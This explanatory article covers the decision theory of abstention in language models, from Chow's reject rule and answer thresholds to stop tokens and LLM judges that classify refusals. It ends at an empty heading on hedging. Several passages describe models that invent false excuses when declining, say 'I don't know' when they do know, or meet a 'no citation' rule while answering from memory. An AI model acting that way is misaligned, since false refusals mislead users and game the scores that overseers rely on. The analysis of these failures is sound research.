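# What it costs a language model to say "I don't know"

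## The reject option and the threshold for answering

In machine learning, abstention means that a program withholds an answer because it is too likely to be wrong. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, abstain in words, often with some version of "I don't know". The theory of when to abstain is much older than language models and comes from work on classifiers, programs that sort each input into one of a fixed set of categories, such as scanned marks into letters of the alphabet. An ordinary classifier labels every input, even a badly smudged letter. A classifier with a *reject option* can also output "no decision", and the input then usually goes to a slower procedure, such as reading by a person.

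Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957) applied statistical decision theory to machine reading. It assigned a numerical loss to the consequence of each action the machine could take, then chose the design with the lowest expected loss. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best possible rule for deciding when to reject an input and showed the rate at which rejections reduce errors. Researchers who study language models still use the 1970 paper's calculations.

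### Coverage and selective risk

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe a classifier with a reject option as a pair of functions. The function f picks a label for an input x, and the selection function g gives the probability, usually 0 or 1, that the classifier outputs that label. *Coverage* is the share of inputs the classifier answers, Φ = E[g(X)]. *Selective risk* is the average loss on those inputs, R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / Φ, where ℓ is the loss from giving the label f(X) when the truth is Y. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label, selective risk is the error rate among the answers given.

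Suppose a machine reads 100 letters. Its best guess has a 98% chance of being right on 50 of them, a 90% chance on 30, and a 60% chance on the other 20. In the last column of the table, the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection.

| Policy | Coverage | Expected errors | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 12 | 12% | 12 |
| Reject the 20 hardest | 80% | 4 | 5% | 8 |
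| Reject the 50 hardest | 50% | 1 | 2% | 11 |

Coverage and selective risk need to be read together, since a machine can reach a very low error rate by answering almost nothing. Plotting one against the other gives a curve, the *risk-coverage trade-off*, along which further rejections bring diminishing returns. In the example, the first 20 rejections remove 8 errors, and the next 30 remove only 3. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, some distributions of inputs force any learner that guarantees zero errors to reject every case, even though the data has no noise and a perfect classifier exists.

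### Chow's rule

Let a correct answer cost nothing, an error 1, and a rejection c, the *rejection cost*. If the machine's best guess has probability p of being correct, answering costs 1 − p on average. Rejecting costs c whatever p may be. Answering is therefore cheaper when 1 − p < c, which gives Chow's rule:

answer only when p > 1 − c.

At exact equality the choice makes no difference to the expected cost.

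With c = 0.2, five rejections cost as much as one error, and the machine should answer only when its guess is more than 80% likely to be right. In the example, it should reject the 20 hardest letters, because answering them would cost 8 and rejecting them costs 4. It should answer the 30 letters in the middle, at a cost of 3, since rejecting them would cost 6. The total cost is then 8, the lowest in the table. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) states the same rule as three zones for a classifier with two labels, positive and negative. The machine answers "positive" if the probability of positive is above 0.8, answers "negative" if it is below 0.2, and rejects anything in between.

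Work on classifiers usually keeps the rejection cost c below 0.5. With two labels, a coin toss is right half the time, so rejecting is never better than guessing when c is above 0.5. This limit does not apply to open questions, where the best guess may have almost no chance of being right, as with a stranger's date of birth. Even with c at 0.9, which sets the threshold for answering at 0.1, a model would still decline many such questions.

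The rule also explains the diminishing returns from rejecting more cases. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), which applies Chow's analysis to quantum measurement, restates the result that the slope of the curve of errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold, c. The last case worth rejecting has an error probability of exactly c, so rejecting it removes c errors on average. As a designer lowers c, the additional cases rejected are less and less likely to be errors, so each rejection removes less error than the one before.

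Some designers cannot name c, for instance because errors and rejections are measured in different units, such as injured patients and hours of a doctor's time. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compared Chow's formulation with two that don't require a rejection cost to be specified. One maximizes coverage while keeping selective risk under a target, and the other minimizes selective risk while keeping coverage above a target. They proved that all three lead to the same kind of strategy, a cut-off on the expected loss, with a random choice for cases exactly on it. A target therefore still implies a rejection cost, or a range of them. Requiring a selective risk of at most 5% from the letter-reading machine gives the middle row of the table, which Chow's rule also gives for any c between 0.1 and 0.4.

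### The general threshold

Tests of language models mostly count points instead of losses, in the manner of a school exam. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer −λ, and an abstention γ. The number λ is the *error penalty* and γ the *abstention value*. A model whose answer has probability p of being correct can expect

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

points from answering, and γ points from abstaining. Answering is better when p(1 + λ) − λ > γ, that is, when

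p > t = (λ + γ) / (1 + λ).

This t is the *answer threshold*. Its numerator is how much more an abstention scores than an error, and its denominator is how much more a correct answer scores than an error. The formula makes sense only if γ, the score for abstaining, lies between −λ, the score for an error, and 1, the score for a correct answer. If γ were above this range, the model should always abstain, and if it were below, the model should always answer.

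Chow's rule is the case λ = 0 and γ = 1 − c. Subtracting each of Chow's losses from 1 gives a score of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and 1 − c for a rejection, so the threshold is t = 1 − c. In another common case, abstentions score nothing (γ = 0) and the threshold is λ / (1 + λ). Solving for λ gives the penalty needed for a desired threshold, λ = t / (1 − t). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75, 9 for 0.9 and 99 for 0.99.

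Adding the same constant to all the scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the threshold t, so scoring rules that look different can make the same behaviour optimal. For example, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) expresses the threshold to models both as a reward for abstaining and as a penalty for errors, while *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − τ points for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, where τ is the threshold. All the rows below have a threshold of 0.8.

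| Form | Correct | Wrong | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's losses, c = 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Points, λ = 0 and γ = 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Points, λ = 4 and γ = 0 | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| Points, τ = 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |

The derivation also shows how many points a bad decision loses. On average, answering scores (1 + λ)(p − t) points more than abstaining, which is negative when p is below t. When λ is 4 and the threshold is 0.8, a model that answers loses an average of 0.1 points at p = 0.78 and 3 points at p = 0.2. Misjudging a close case loses little, and most of the loss comes from confident guesses on questions the model is very unlikely to get right.

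### What has to be true for the rule to work

Chow's rule assumes a single way of declining. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, write it as one symbol, ∅, that replaces the prediction, though they note that a classifier that attaches several labels to one input can withhold some and return the rest. In *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, the classifier's only alternative to a label is the output "I don't know". Some work on language models also uses a single option. *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025), on mathematical reasoning, adds one abstention action with a fixed loss to the model's possible outputs and applies Chow's rule to it. That one loss has to cover whatever happens to the declined case afterwards. Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, mentions passing such cases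 to a human expert or another model, and these would hardly cost the same.

The designer must also set the rejection cost before the system runs. Chow's 1957 abstract calls the weights "preassigned". According to Hendrickx and colleagues, the literature typically treats the rejection cost as constant, even though it may vary in reality. Some theory, such as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), does let it vary from case to case. The threshold then varies too, but the designer still has to supply the cost for each case.

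The assumption that a usable estimate of p is available has drawn the most technical work. Chow proved the rule optimal for exactly known probabilities, but a trained classifier has only estimates. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, considered two overlapping classes. If the estimates are too high for one class and too low for the other, a single threshold accepts cases of the first that it should reject and rejects cases of the second that it should accept, and no value of the threshold corrects both errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and tested this on 10,944 pixels from images of farmland in England, with five types of ground cover. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, accuracy was higher than under Chow's rule at every rejection rate up to 20%. The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's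 advantage, because they tuned both rules on the same pixels they used for testing, and five adjustable thresholds will fit a given set of pixels better than one.

The machine does not need an exact estimate of p, though. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that at c = 0.2 it only has to place p on the right side of 0.8, so it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. Franc and colleagues likewise need only a score that ranks inputs correctly by expected loss, plus a cut-off. Neither relaxation covers unfamiliar inputs. Hendrickx and colleagues separate *ambiguity rejection*, where the right label is hard to determine from the input, from *novelty rejection*, where the input resembles nothing in the training data. Many classifiers estimate only how probable each label is given the input and do not measure how unusual the input is, so their estimates of p can be badly wrong on unfamiliar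 inputs, where rejection would be most useful.

A language model also needs an estimate of p, which a scoring rule does not provide. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that its own rule gives the model an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its true chance of success. There is evidence that models do act on some internal estimate. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Qwen 80B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 1,000 questions with no instruction about a threshold, and it readily abstained once its confidence fell below about 67.5%. Chow's rule would produce the same cut-off with c = 0.325, although nobody had given the model a value for c. How well such a cut-off works depends on how closely the model's confidence matches its actual rate of success.

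### Not knowing, having no answer, and declining for safety

People use "refusal" for replies that have little in common. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, defines abstention broadly as the refusal to answer a query. It covers questions that nobody could answer, answers in which the model has too little confidence, and requests that conflict with human values. This grouping is practical for a chatbot's designer, since the user goes without an answer in every case, but the threshold formula shows why it is unsuitable for analyzing the cost of abstaining.

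*Abstention* in the narrow sense is a reply that withholds an answer because the model does not know it or is not sure enough. The question has a correct answer, but p is low. A request for the cotangent of −540° is different because the value is undefined, so a model that points this out has replied correctly and deserves the full point, not γ. Safety refusals are also different because p may be close to 1. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison may well be able to explain it correctly. The reason to refuse is the harm that a correct answer would do, but the formula scores every correct answer as a success, so no choice of error penalty will produce sensible safety refusals.

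Some evidence suggests that these differences also exist inside the models. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) tested eleven models on mathematical and programming questions, half of them impossible by the rules of the subject. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and a *direction* is a particular pattern of change across that list. Du and Hu found a direction that separated impossible questions from answerable ones before the model had written a word, with an average score of 0.939 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The cosine between this direction and the one that earlier research had tied to safety refusals averaged 0.087, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. That is small, but 2 to 13 times the value for random directions. Yet the models often answered the impossible questions as if they were sound. Du and Hu did not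 look for a direction that marks plain ignorance.

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UA-Bench, a benchmark of more than 3,500 questions. For each question, a model must give an answer, declare that the question has no unique answer, or declare that the answer is beyond its abilities. The distinction matters because a faulty question calls for clarification from the user, while a gap in the model's knowledge calls for a search or another tool. Ren and colleagues tested 18 models, most of them from 2025, and scored each kind of declaration from 0 to 100 with a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On factual questions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for identifying faulty questions and 29.0 for recognising its own limits. On reasoning problems, the largest Qwen3 model scored 84.8 for recognising its limits in its ordinary version and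 0.0 in the version that reasons at length before replying, though the two versions were almost equally accurate. Ren and colleagues suspect that training for long reasoning makes a model more likely to presume that a solution exists, so that when it fails to find one, it declares the question faulty. They also note that most earlier research on abstention used unanswerable questions, which models already handle fairly well. A good score on those questions is weak evidence that a model will say "I don't know" when a question does have an answer.

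## Why a refusal written as text has no fixed cost

Chow's rule assigns the same cost to every rejection. This is a natural simplification for a classifier, which always rejects with the same symbol. A language model declines by writing a reply, and some replies leave the user better off than others.

Suppose a user asks when the footbridge in a small town opened, and the model isn't sure of the year. It might write any of these:

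- "I don't know."
- "I'm not sure, but the town council's minutes should give the year."
- "No record of the opening survives."

None of the three replies gives the year. The bare "I don't know" gives the user no help finding it, while the pointer to the minutes may save them an afternoon of searching. If the model invented the claim about lost records, the user may abandon a search that would have succeeded.

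### The cost as an average over replies

Let A(x) be the set of replies to a question x that count as abstentions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses such a set for each prompt, but the binary grading it analyzes scores every reply in the set 0. Suppose instead that each reply r in A(x) has its own value v(x, r, u) for a user u, on the scale where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −λ. This value is an average over what may happen next, since the user might give up, search the web or ask an expert.

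If a model m writes reply r with probability m(r | x), its abstention value is

γ(x, u, m) = Σ m(r | x) · v(x, r, u) / Σ m(r | x),

where both sums run over A(x). The denominator is the probability that the model abstains at all, so γ is the average value of the refusals the model tends to write. The answer threshold keeps its form, t = (λ + γ) / (1 + λ). In Chow's units, where an error costs 1 and a correct answer nothing, an abstention costs 1 − t = (1 − γ) / (1 + λ). Both numbers now depend on the question, the user and the model.

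The table shows illustrative values for the three replies, with an error penalty of 3. In this example, a developer trains the model to give reasons when it declines, and the model learns to invent some of them.

| Reply | Value | Threshold if the model always wrote it | Share of refusals before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0.75 | 60% | 20% |
| Pointer to the minutes | 0.4 | 0.85 | 30% | 40% |
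| Invented loss of records | −2 | 0.25 | 10% | 40% |

The average value of a refusal falls from −0.08 to −0.64, and the threshold falls from 0.73 to 0.59. A best guess that is 65% likely to be right would score −0.4 on average, so the model does better to abstain before the training but to guess after it, even though its knowledge and the error penalty haven't changed.

A little calculus shows what the classical theory leaves out. For a given question, let a be the probability that the model abstains and S the average score of the answers it gives. Its expected score is J = (1 − a)S + aγ, and a small change in the model changes this by

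dJ = (γ − S) da + (1 − a) dS + a dγ.

The three terms correspond to changes in how often the model abstains, how good its answers are, and how well it writes refusals. With a single rejection symbol, γ is constant, so the last term is zero.

An ideal model would always give the most valuable refusal available. γ would then be the highest value in the set, and it would depend on the question and the user but not on which refusals the model tends to give. Binary grading doesn't reward a model for moving towards this ideal, because every refusal scores 0. A test can give all refusals the same score, but that doesn't change what happens to the user.

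Real models word their refusals in many ways. Wen and colleagues list five types, including refuting the question, presenting several views without choosing one, and admitting a lack of knowledge. They also place abstention on a scale from 0 for a full answer to 1 for a full refusal. The scale measures how much a reply withholds rather than what it is worth, so all three replies about the bridge would score 1.

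Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how ten small open models begin their refusals. They collected the first tokens (words or pieces of words) of replies to unanswerable questions, which began phrases as different as "Insufficient evidence", "Ambiguous" and "Beyond my knowledge". Just before each reply, they compared the model's highest score for any of these tokens with its highest score for any other token. On average, this comparison correctly predicted 97.6% of a model's decisions to answer or abstain. In these models, then, the decision to abstain can usually be detected before the first word, when almost all of the refusal's wording is still undecided.

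### Refusals that are false

A rejection symbol can carry a high penalty, but it cannot be false, because it asserts nothing. A refusal written as text can be false. "I don't know" is a claim about the model and is false if the model does know, while "No record survives" is a claim about the world and can be false whether or not the model knows the year.

This creates a difficulty for any scoring rule that sorts replies into correct, wrong and abstaining. Kalai and colleagues divide plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and for hallucinations they count any text containing at least one plausible falsehood as an error. They assume that "I don't know" is not an error, so a model that outputs nothing else makes no errors. The assumption is reasonable for the bare phrase, but a reply that abstains by inventing a claim about lost records is an error by the same definition. A binary grader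 that classes this reply as an abstention will give it 0, the same as a blank.

Whether "I don't know" is false can also be unclear, since knowledge comes in degrees. With an error penalty of 99, the answer threshold is 0.99, so a model that is 95% likely to be right should abstain. If it writes "I don't know", it follows the scoring rule but misleads the user, who will probably conclude that the model has no idea. "I'm not certain enough to say" would be accurate. The threshold formula distinguishes between these replies only if they are assigned different values.

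### Varying costs, targets and experts

The classical theory has ways to handle costs that vary or that nobody can specify. The most direct is to replace the constant c with a function c(x). In the version of Chow's rule that *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* uses, the system answers only when p > 1 − c(x). The paper extends the idea to predicting numbers. Under squared error, the best system declines a case if the variance of the possible values exceeds c(x).

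A function of this kind can assign a low cost to declining a trivia question and a high cost to declining an urgent medical one. It can also reflect differences between users if the input x includes facts about them. For a model that no longer changes, it can even account for how refusals are worded, because the average cost of that model's refusals to x is a single number for each x, and Chow's rule works with that number. The case against a fixed cost is therefore weakest for such a model.

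Someone still has to estimate the function by sampling the model's refusals and finding out what each one leads to. The larger gap appears during training, because the paper's training loss includes c(x) as a constant weight. Training therefore changes which cases the system declines but not the cost of declining them. With a language model, the same training may also change the refusals themselves, which would immediately make c(x) out of date.

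When nobody can specify a cost, designers usually set a target for selective risk or coverage instead, but neither measures the quality of the refusals. Franc and colleagues point out that a classifier's predictions on the rejected inputs can be arbitrary, because selective risk ignores them. That does no harm when nobody sees those predictions, but a language model's user reads whatever it writes when it declines. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions, gets 4 of those wrong and declines the other 20. Its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%, whether the 20 refusals are honest or all contain invented reasons.

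The third approach derives the rejection cost from what happens after a rejection. Soen shows that one choice of loss function is equivalent to handing each rejected case to a second, ideal model and counting that model's loss as the cost. If the handover is automatic and the second model sees only the original question, the wording of the refusal doesn't affect the cost. The cost then depends only on how well the second model handles each question, which a developer can measure.

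Human experts are less predictable, because they react to being told that a system has declined. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people recruited online whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. An AI system had deferred on all the photographs. People were right 58.4% of the time when they saw no message about the system, and 61.9% when a message said that it had deferred. If their time were free, the rejection cost would equal their error rate, so the message would lower that cost from 0.416 to 0.381 and raise Chow's threshold from 0.584 to 0.619.

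A message can also do harm. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes that can occur together. They randomly assigned 134 of the clinicians to an AI that withheld some predictions about these causes and showed a message that the model "defers to you" instead. The other 125 saw every prediction. When the AI deferred on a cause, the first group failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% for clinicians working without AI, even though everyone in that group had first confirmed that a deferral expressed no opinion about the patient.

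The two studies' tasks differed too much for a comparison to explain why the message helped in one and hurt in the other. Both studies used classifiers with fixed messages, so they provide no direct evidence about refusals that a language model writes. They do show that an expert's past accuracy is not a reliable estimate of the cost of a deferral.

### A stop action outside the text

Another solution is to give the language model a rejection symbol after all. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a special token with that meaning to the vocabulary of several models and continued their training on ordinary text. Whenever a model's top prediction for the next token was wrong, the training target moved partly from the correct token to the new one. The share moved was

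½ × (1 − probability of the correct token / probability of the top token).

If the correct token had a probability of 10% and the most likely token had 40%, the training target was 62.5% for the correct token and 37.5% for the "I don't know" token. An extra term penalised probability on the new token wherever the model's prediction was right. Without these limits, training collapsed, and the model put most of its probability on the new token everywhere.

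The results for Mistral 7B, the largest model they trained, depended on the questions. On the trivia set TriviaQA, it answered 52% of all questions correctly both before and after training, while its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer rose from 52.0% to 72.5%. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, accuracy on answered questions rose from 35.5% to 78.1%, but the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 35.5% to 20.5%. The trained model answered only about a quarter of them. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, the trained model outscores the original on PopQA once the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.26 points.

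The token did not fully replace refusals in words. Cohen and colleagues checked 200 of the trained Mistral model's wrong completions by hand and found that in 16% of them the model had written something like "unknown" or "mystery". The token also stands for only one missing word, so its presence doesn't settle how a system should treat a whole reply. When the team tested the model on summarising documents, they had to ignore the token because it was so likely to appear somewhere in a longer text.

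*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a reserved action that ends the whole reply. Its main application is mathematics, where a model may go wrong early in a long solution. A correct final answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. Stopping earns a fixed reward between 0 and 1, which represents the value of whatever takes over, such as a human expert or a more capable model. Since λ is 0 here, the answer threshold equals this reward.

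Before each new token, the system estimates the probability that the finished answer will be correct, given the question and the text so far. It stops if this probability is below the reward and otherwise writes the next token. In effect, it applies Chow's rule at every token. With a reward of 0.3, the system would continue if a doubtful step lowered the estimate from 0.6 to 0.4, and it would stop if a later mistake lowered it to 0.2.

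Calculating the exact value of continuing would be circular, because that value depends on the chance to stop later, which depends on the stopping rule. Davidov and colleagues avoid this by using the success probability of the original model, which never stops early. They proved that, if this probability is known exactly, the rule scores at least as well on average as either finishing every solution or deciding from the question alone. It can score lower than a rule that checks once at a later point, since some solutions recover from a bad start. The scoring doesn't penalize token use, so stopping early saves computation but adds no points.

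A small network estimates the probability from the model's internal state, after training on finished solutions labeled by whether the final answer was right. The main tests used two small open models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On competition problems, Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it finished every solution. When the system stopped 90% of its solutions, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the best alternative method at the same rate. Qwen was right 43% of the time when it finished every solution. With 90% stopped, 91% of its remaining answers were correct, compared with 75% for the best alternative. On grade-school problems, where both models started at 87% or 88%, stopping a tenth of the solutions raised accuracy on the rest to 92%.

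These gains come with lower coverage. Out of 100 competition problems, Phi-3 solves 16 if it finishes them all and about 6 if it finishes only 10. Stopping is worthwhile only if each stop is worth more than about 0.11 points, and the experiments did not measure what a stop is worth to anyone. Davidov and colleagues set the threshold to produce a chosen rate of stopping, then estimated the reward that this threshold implied, so the fixed reward worked much like a coverage target. They suggest that future work could vary the reward with the question and the text written so far, since they argue that a nearly solved problem is worth continuing even at moderate confidence.

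### What the user sees after a stop

A stop action is an instruction to the software around the model, and the developer still has to decide what appears on the screen. The simplest choice is one fixed sentence. The model's habits then don't affect the wording, and further training can't make it worse. The developer can also choose a sentence that, unlike "I don't know", is always true, such as "The system stopped before finishing this answer".

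Using a fixed sentence rules out useful refusals as well as harmful ones. In the footbridge example, a plain notice is worth 0, which is better than the retrained model's average of −0.64 but worse than the pointer to the council's minutes, at 0.4. The notice's cost also still varies with the question and the user, since its wording is the same whether the question is urgent or idle. A developer who wants a more helpful notice could ask a language model to explain each stop, but the explanations would vary in value and could be false, like any other refusal in text.

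If a model stops without explanation, users also can't tell why. In a further experiment, Davidov and colleagues used the same action to cut off toxic text. A product that used it for both likely mistakes and safety refusals would need a separate notice for each so that users could tell them apart.

Stopping a reply partway is harder to handle when users see the text as the model writes it. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can score a reply after every token and halt it before a falsehood is complete, but the text already sent stays with the user. For a mathematical problem, that text could be a sound first step or the mistake that triggered the stop. A product can avoid this by holding back the text until the reply is complete, but then users wait longer for every reply, including those the monitor never interrupts.

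## Deciding which replies count as abstentions

Before giving abstentions the value γ, a tester must decide which replies count as abstentions. The tester can require a fixed phrase, search replies for typical phrases, or have another language model judge each reply. The choice of method can change a model's score even if its replies stay the same.

### Fixed phrases and phrase lists

Requiring a fixed phrase makes it almost trivial to decide which replies are abstentions. One prompt in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* required models to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain". A phrase search and a language model then classified only 0.4% of replies differently. But a fixed phrase rules out helpful refusals, and adding this instruction also raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%.

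A required phrase also needs a single meaning. In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o about Singapore government policies after removing the relevant fact from the reference material. One of their prompts told the model to say "no citation" if it found no relevant fact. A model can obey this by answering from memory and adding "no citation", so the phrase alone doesn't show whether it abstained.

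If models can choose their own words, the tester can search their replies for common abstention phrases. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* used a list of ten, including "I don't know", "not sure", "cannot answer" and "unknown", and counted a reply as an abstention if its first sentence contained any of them. This kind of search takes little computation and always classifies the same text the same way, but it ignores meaning. It would count "The Tomb of the Unknown Soldier" as an abstention and "No record of the opening survives" as a wrong answer. The second result penalises the invented excuse in the footbridge example, but a true statement of that kind would be penalised just as much.

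Some earlier benchmarks matched replies more loosely, by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measuring its similarity to typical refusals. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) rejected this method for *AbstentionBench* because it works poorly across the many situations in which a model should abstain. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets, with questions that range from medical cases to moral dilemmas, and uses a language model as the judge instead.

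### What judges count as an abstention

A judge receives the question, the reply and instructions that define abstention, and outputs "yes" or "no". Definitions differ most over replies that express doubt but still give an answer.

Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly. They instruct their judge to class a reply as an answer only if it responds to the question as written "without sufficiently expressing caveats or uncertainty". If the facts may have changed since the model's training, even an approximate answer with a disclaimer counts as an abstention. The instructions don't specify how many caveats are sufficient.

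Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, take the opposite view. Their benchmark covers embodied question answering, in which a robot answers questions about the rooms it has seen. Their judge's instructions begin almost the same way as AbstentionBench's, but any candidate answer counts as an answer, however doubtful. This includes "Most likely red" and a reply that answers one reasonable reading of the question with a disclaimer. Foo and colleagues are equally strict, and their judge must answer "no" if the model tries to answer "in any way, shape or form".

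Judges also differ in the extra information they are given. Kirichenko and colleagues give their judge a label for whether the model should have abstained, with a warning that the label may be unreliable. Wu and colleagues give theirs the reference answer. This information may help with unclear replies, but it could also bias the verdict towards the behaviour counted as correct on the benchmark.

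Suppose a user asks when the footbridge opened, and the model replies, "I'm not sure, but it was most likely 1931. My information may be out of date." The table shows the result of applying each rule as written, with an error penalty of 3 and an abstention value of 0, though a real judge might not follow its instructions exactly.

| Rule | Verdict | Score if 1931 is right | Score if 1931 is wrong |
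|---|---|---|---|
| Required phrase "I abstain" | Answer | 1 | −3 |
| Phrase list, first sentence only | Abstention | 0 | 0 |
| Judge of Kirichenko and colleagues | Abstention | 0 | 0 |
| Judge of Wu and colleagues | Answer | 1 | −3 |
| Judge of Foo and colleagues | Answer | 1 | −3 |

If the guess has a 60% chance of being right, the reply scores −0.6 on average when counted as an answer and 0 when counted as an abstention. Punctuation can also change how the phrase list classifies a reply. "It was most likely 1931, but I'm not sure" counts as an abstention, but "It was most likely 1931. I'm not sure, though" counts as an answer because the doubt comes in the second sentence.

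These differences can reverse the result of a whole test. Suppose a model answers 60 questions plainly, getting 54 right, and gives hedged guesses to another 40, getting 16 right. Under a strict rule, it has 100% coverage, 30% selective risk, and a score of −20 points. Under a lenient rule, it has 60% coverage, 10% selective risk, and a score of 36.

Judges can also confuse not knowing with a correct report that the question has no answer. Kirichenko and colleagues count "Leopards don't have wings" as an abstention when the question assumes that some leopards do, and Wu and colleagues treat corrected premises the same way. That suits a benchmark that tests whether models notice faulty questions, but under a scoring rule that gives γ for abstaining, these replies would receive γ instead of the full point.

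In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) name abstaining and admitting that a question is unanswerable as separate cases, and their judges checked whether a model had done either. They leave open which reply to encourage when information is missing. A model could declare "not enough information" with 100% confidence, which makes the declaration an answer that can be right or wrong, or it could guess with confidence near 0 and point out what is missing.

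### How accurate the judges are

All three research teams compared their benchmarks' judges with human labels. Kirichenko and colleagues found that their judge, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B, was 88% accurate. It identified 83% of the abstentions, and 86% of the replies it flagged were abstentions. GPT-4o identified fewer of the abstentions, 77%, but 96% of the replies it flagged were abstentions. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 92% accurate under their stricter definition. Foo and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 misjudged only 4 of 338 replies.

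Strict definitions may be easier to apply, since a judge only has to look for an attempted answer, not weigh caveats. We can't tell from these figures, because the benchmarks used different questions, models and judges. The figures also don't show which definition is best, because a judge can agree perfectly with people who use a definition that doesn't suit the test.

### Declared and undeclared abstentions

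*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* measured how much the method matters by classifying the same replies in two ways. It tested 12 versions of four small open models on 1,000 short factual questions. The plain scoring prompt told the models to abstain if their probability of being correct was below 75%, but didn't specify how to word an abstention. The main grader was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and the alternative was the list of ten phrases.

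On average, 12.7% of replies were declared abstentions, which both methods recognised. Another 7.7% were undeclared abstentions, where the Qwen grader found no attempt at an answer but the first sentence contained none of the listed phrases. An example would be a reply that discusses the town's bridges and never gives a year. In a further 1.6%, the first sentence contained a listed phrase but the grader found an attempted answer. The phrase list missed more than a third of the abstentions the grader found.

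The average covers models that differed sharply, with nearly all the declared abstentions coming from the three versions of OLMo 3. The final version of Tulu 3 declared an abstention in 0.1% of its replies and abstained without declaring it in 5.1%, so a phrase search would suggest that it almost never abstains. Some undeclared abstentions may not have been decisions to abstain, since about a quarter of those from the final version of OLMo 3 were replies that had reached the length limit.

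A second language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, agreed with the Qwen grader about abstention on 97.5% of a sample of about 3,300 replies, and the phrase list agreed on 93.8%. The author also labelled 240 random replies to the plain prompt as correct, wrong or abstaining, with help from a Claude model. The Qwen grader matched these labels 97.1% of the time, gpt-oss-20b 95.4%, and the phrase list, combined with a search for the correct answer, 83.8%. Both language models graded more accurately than the phrase list, though they could make the same mistakes about what counts as an attempt to answer.

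Even modest disagreement about which replies are abstentions can change scores a lot. With an error penalty of 3, the final OLMo 3 model averaged −0.23 points per question under the Qwen grader and −0.54 under a score based on the phrase list. Differences in which replies counted as abstentions account for 0.27 of this gap, and the rest comes from a difference in how the two scores credit answers. The grader classified 143 of the 1,000 replies as abstentions that the phrase list classified as answers. Only 18% of the model's forced answers to those questions were correct, so counting such a reply as an answer lowers the score for that question by about 2.3 points on average.

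Two of the study's comparisons changed with the grader. The first tested whether models act on their verbal confidence. Under the Qwen grader, models answered 6.2 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. Under the phrase-based grader, the average difference was −3.2 points, which does not support the effect.

The other comparison measured how well models choose which questions to decline. It compared the number of correct answers a model gave up by abstaining with the number it would have given up by declining the same number of questions, but picking those it had rated itself least likely to know the answer to. The phrase-based grader found so few abstentions that only four model versions could be compared. Those four gave up more correct answers through their own choices than they would have by following their ratings, by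 0.2 per 100 abstentions under the Qwen grader and 17.2 under the phrase-based one. The models look much worse at choosing when to abstain under the phrase-based grader, but it also judges correctness differently, so the way it classifies abstentions may not explain the whole change.

The study's other main conclusions held under both graders, including the finding that all 12 versions scored below the always-abstain baseline. The study recommends that researchers state how they classify abstentions and repeat important comparisons with a second method they have checked.

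### Hedging to gain score

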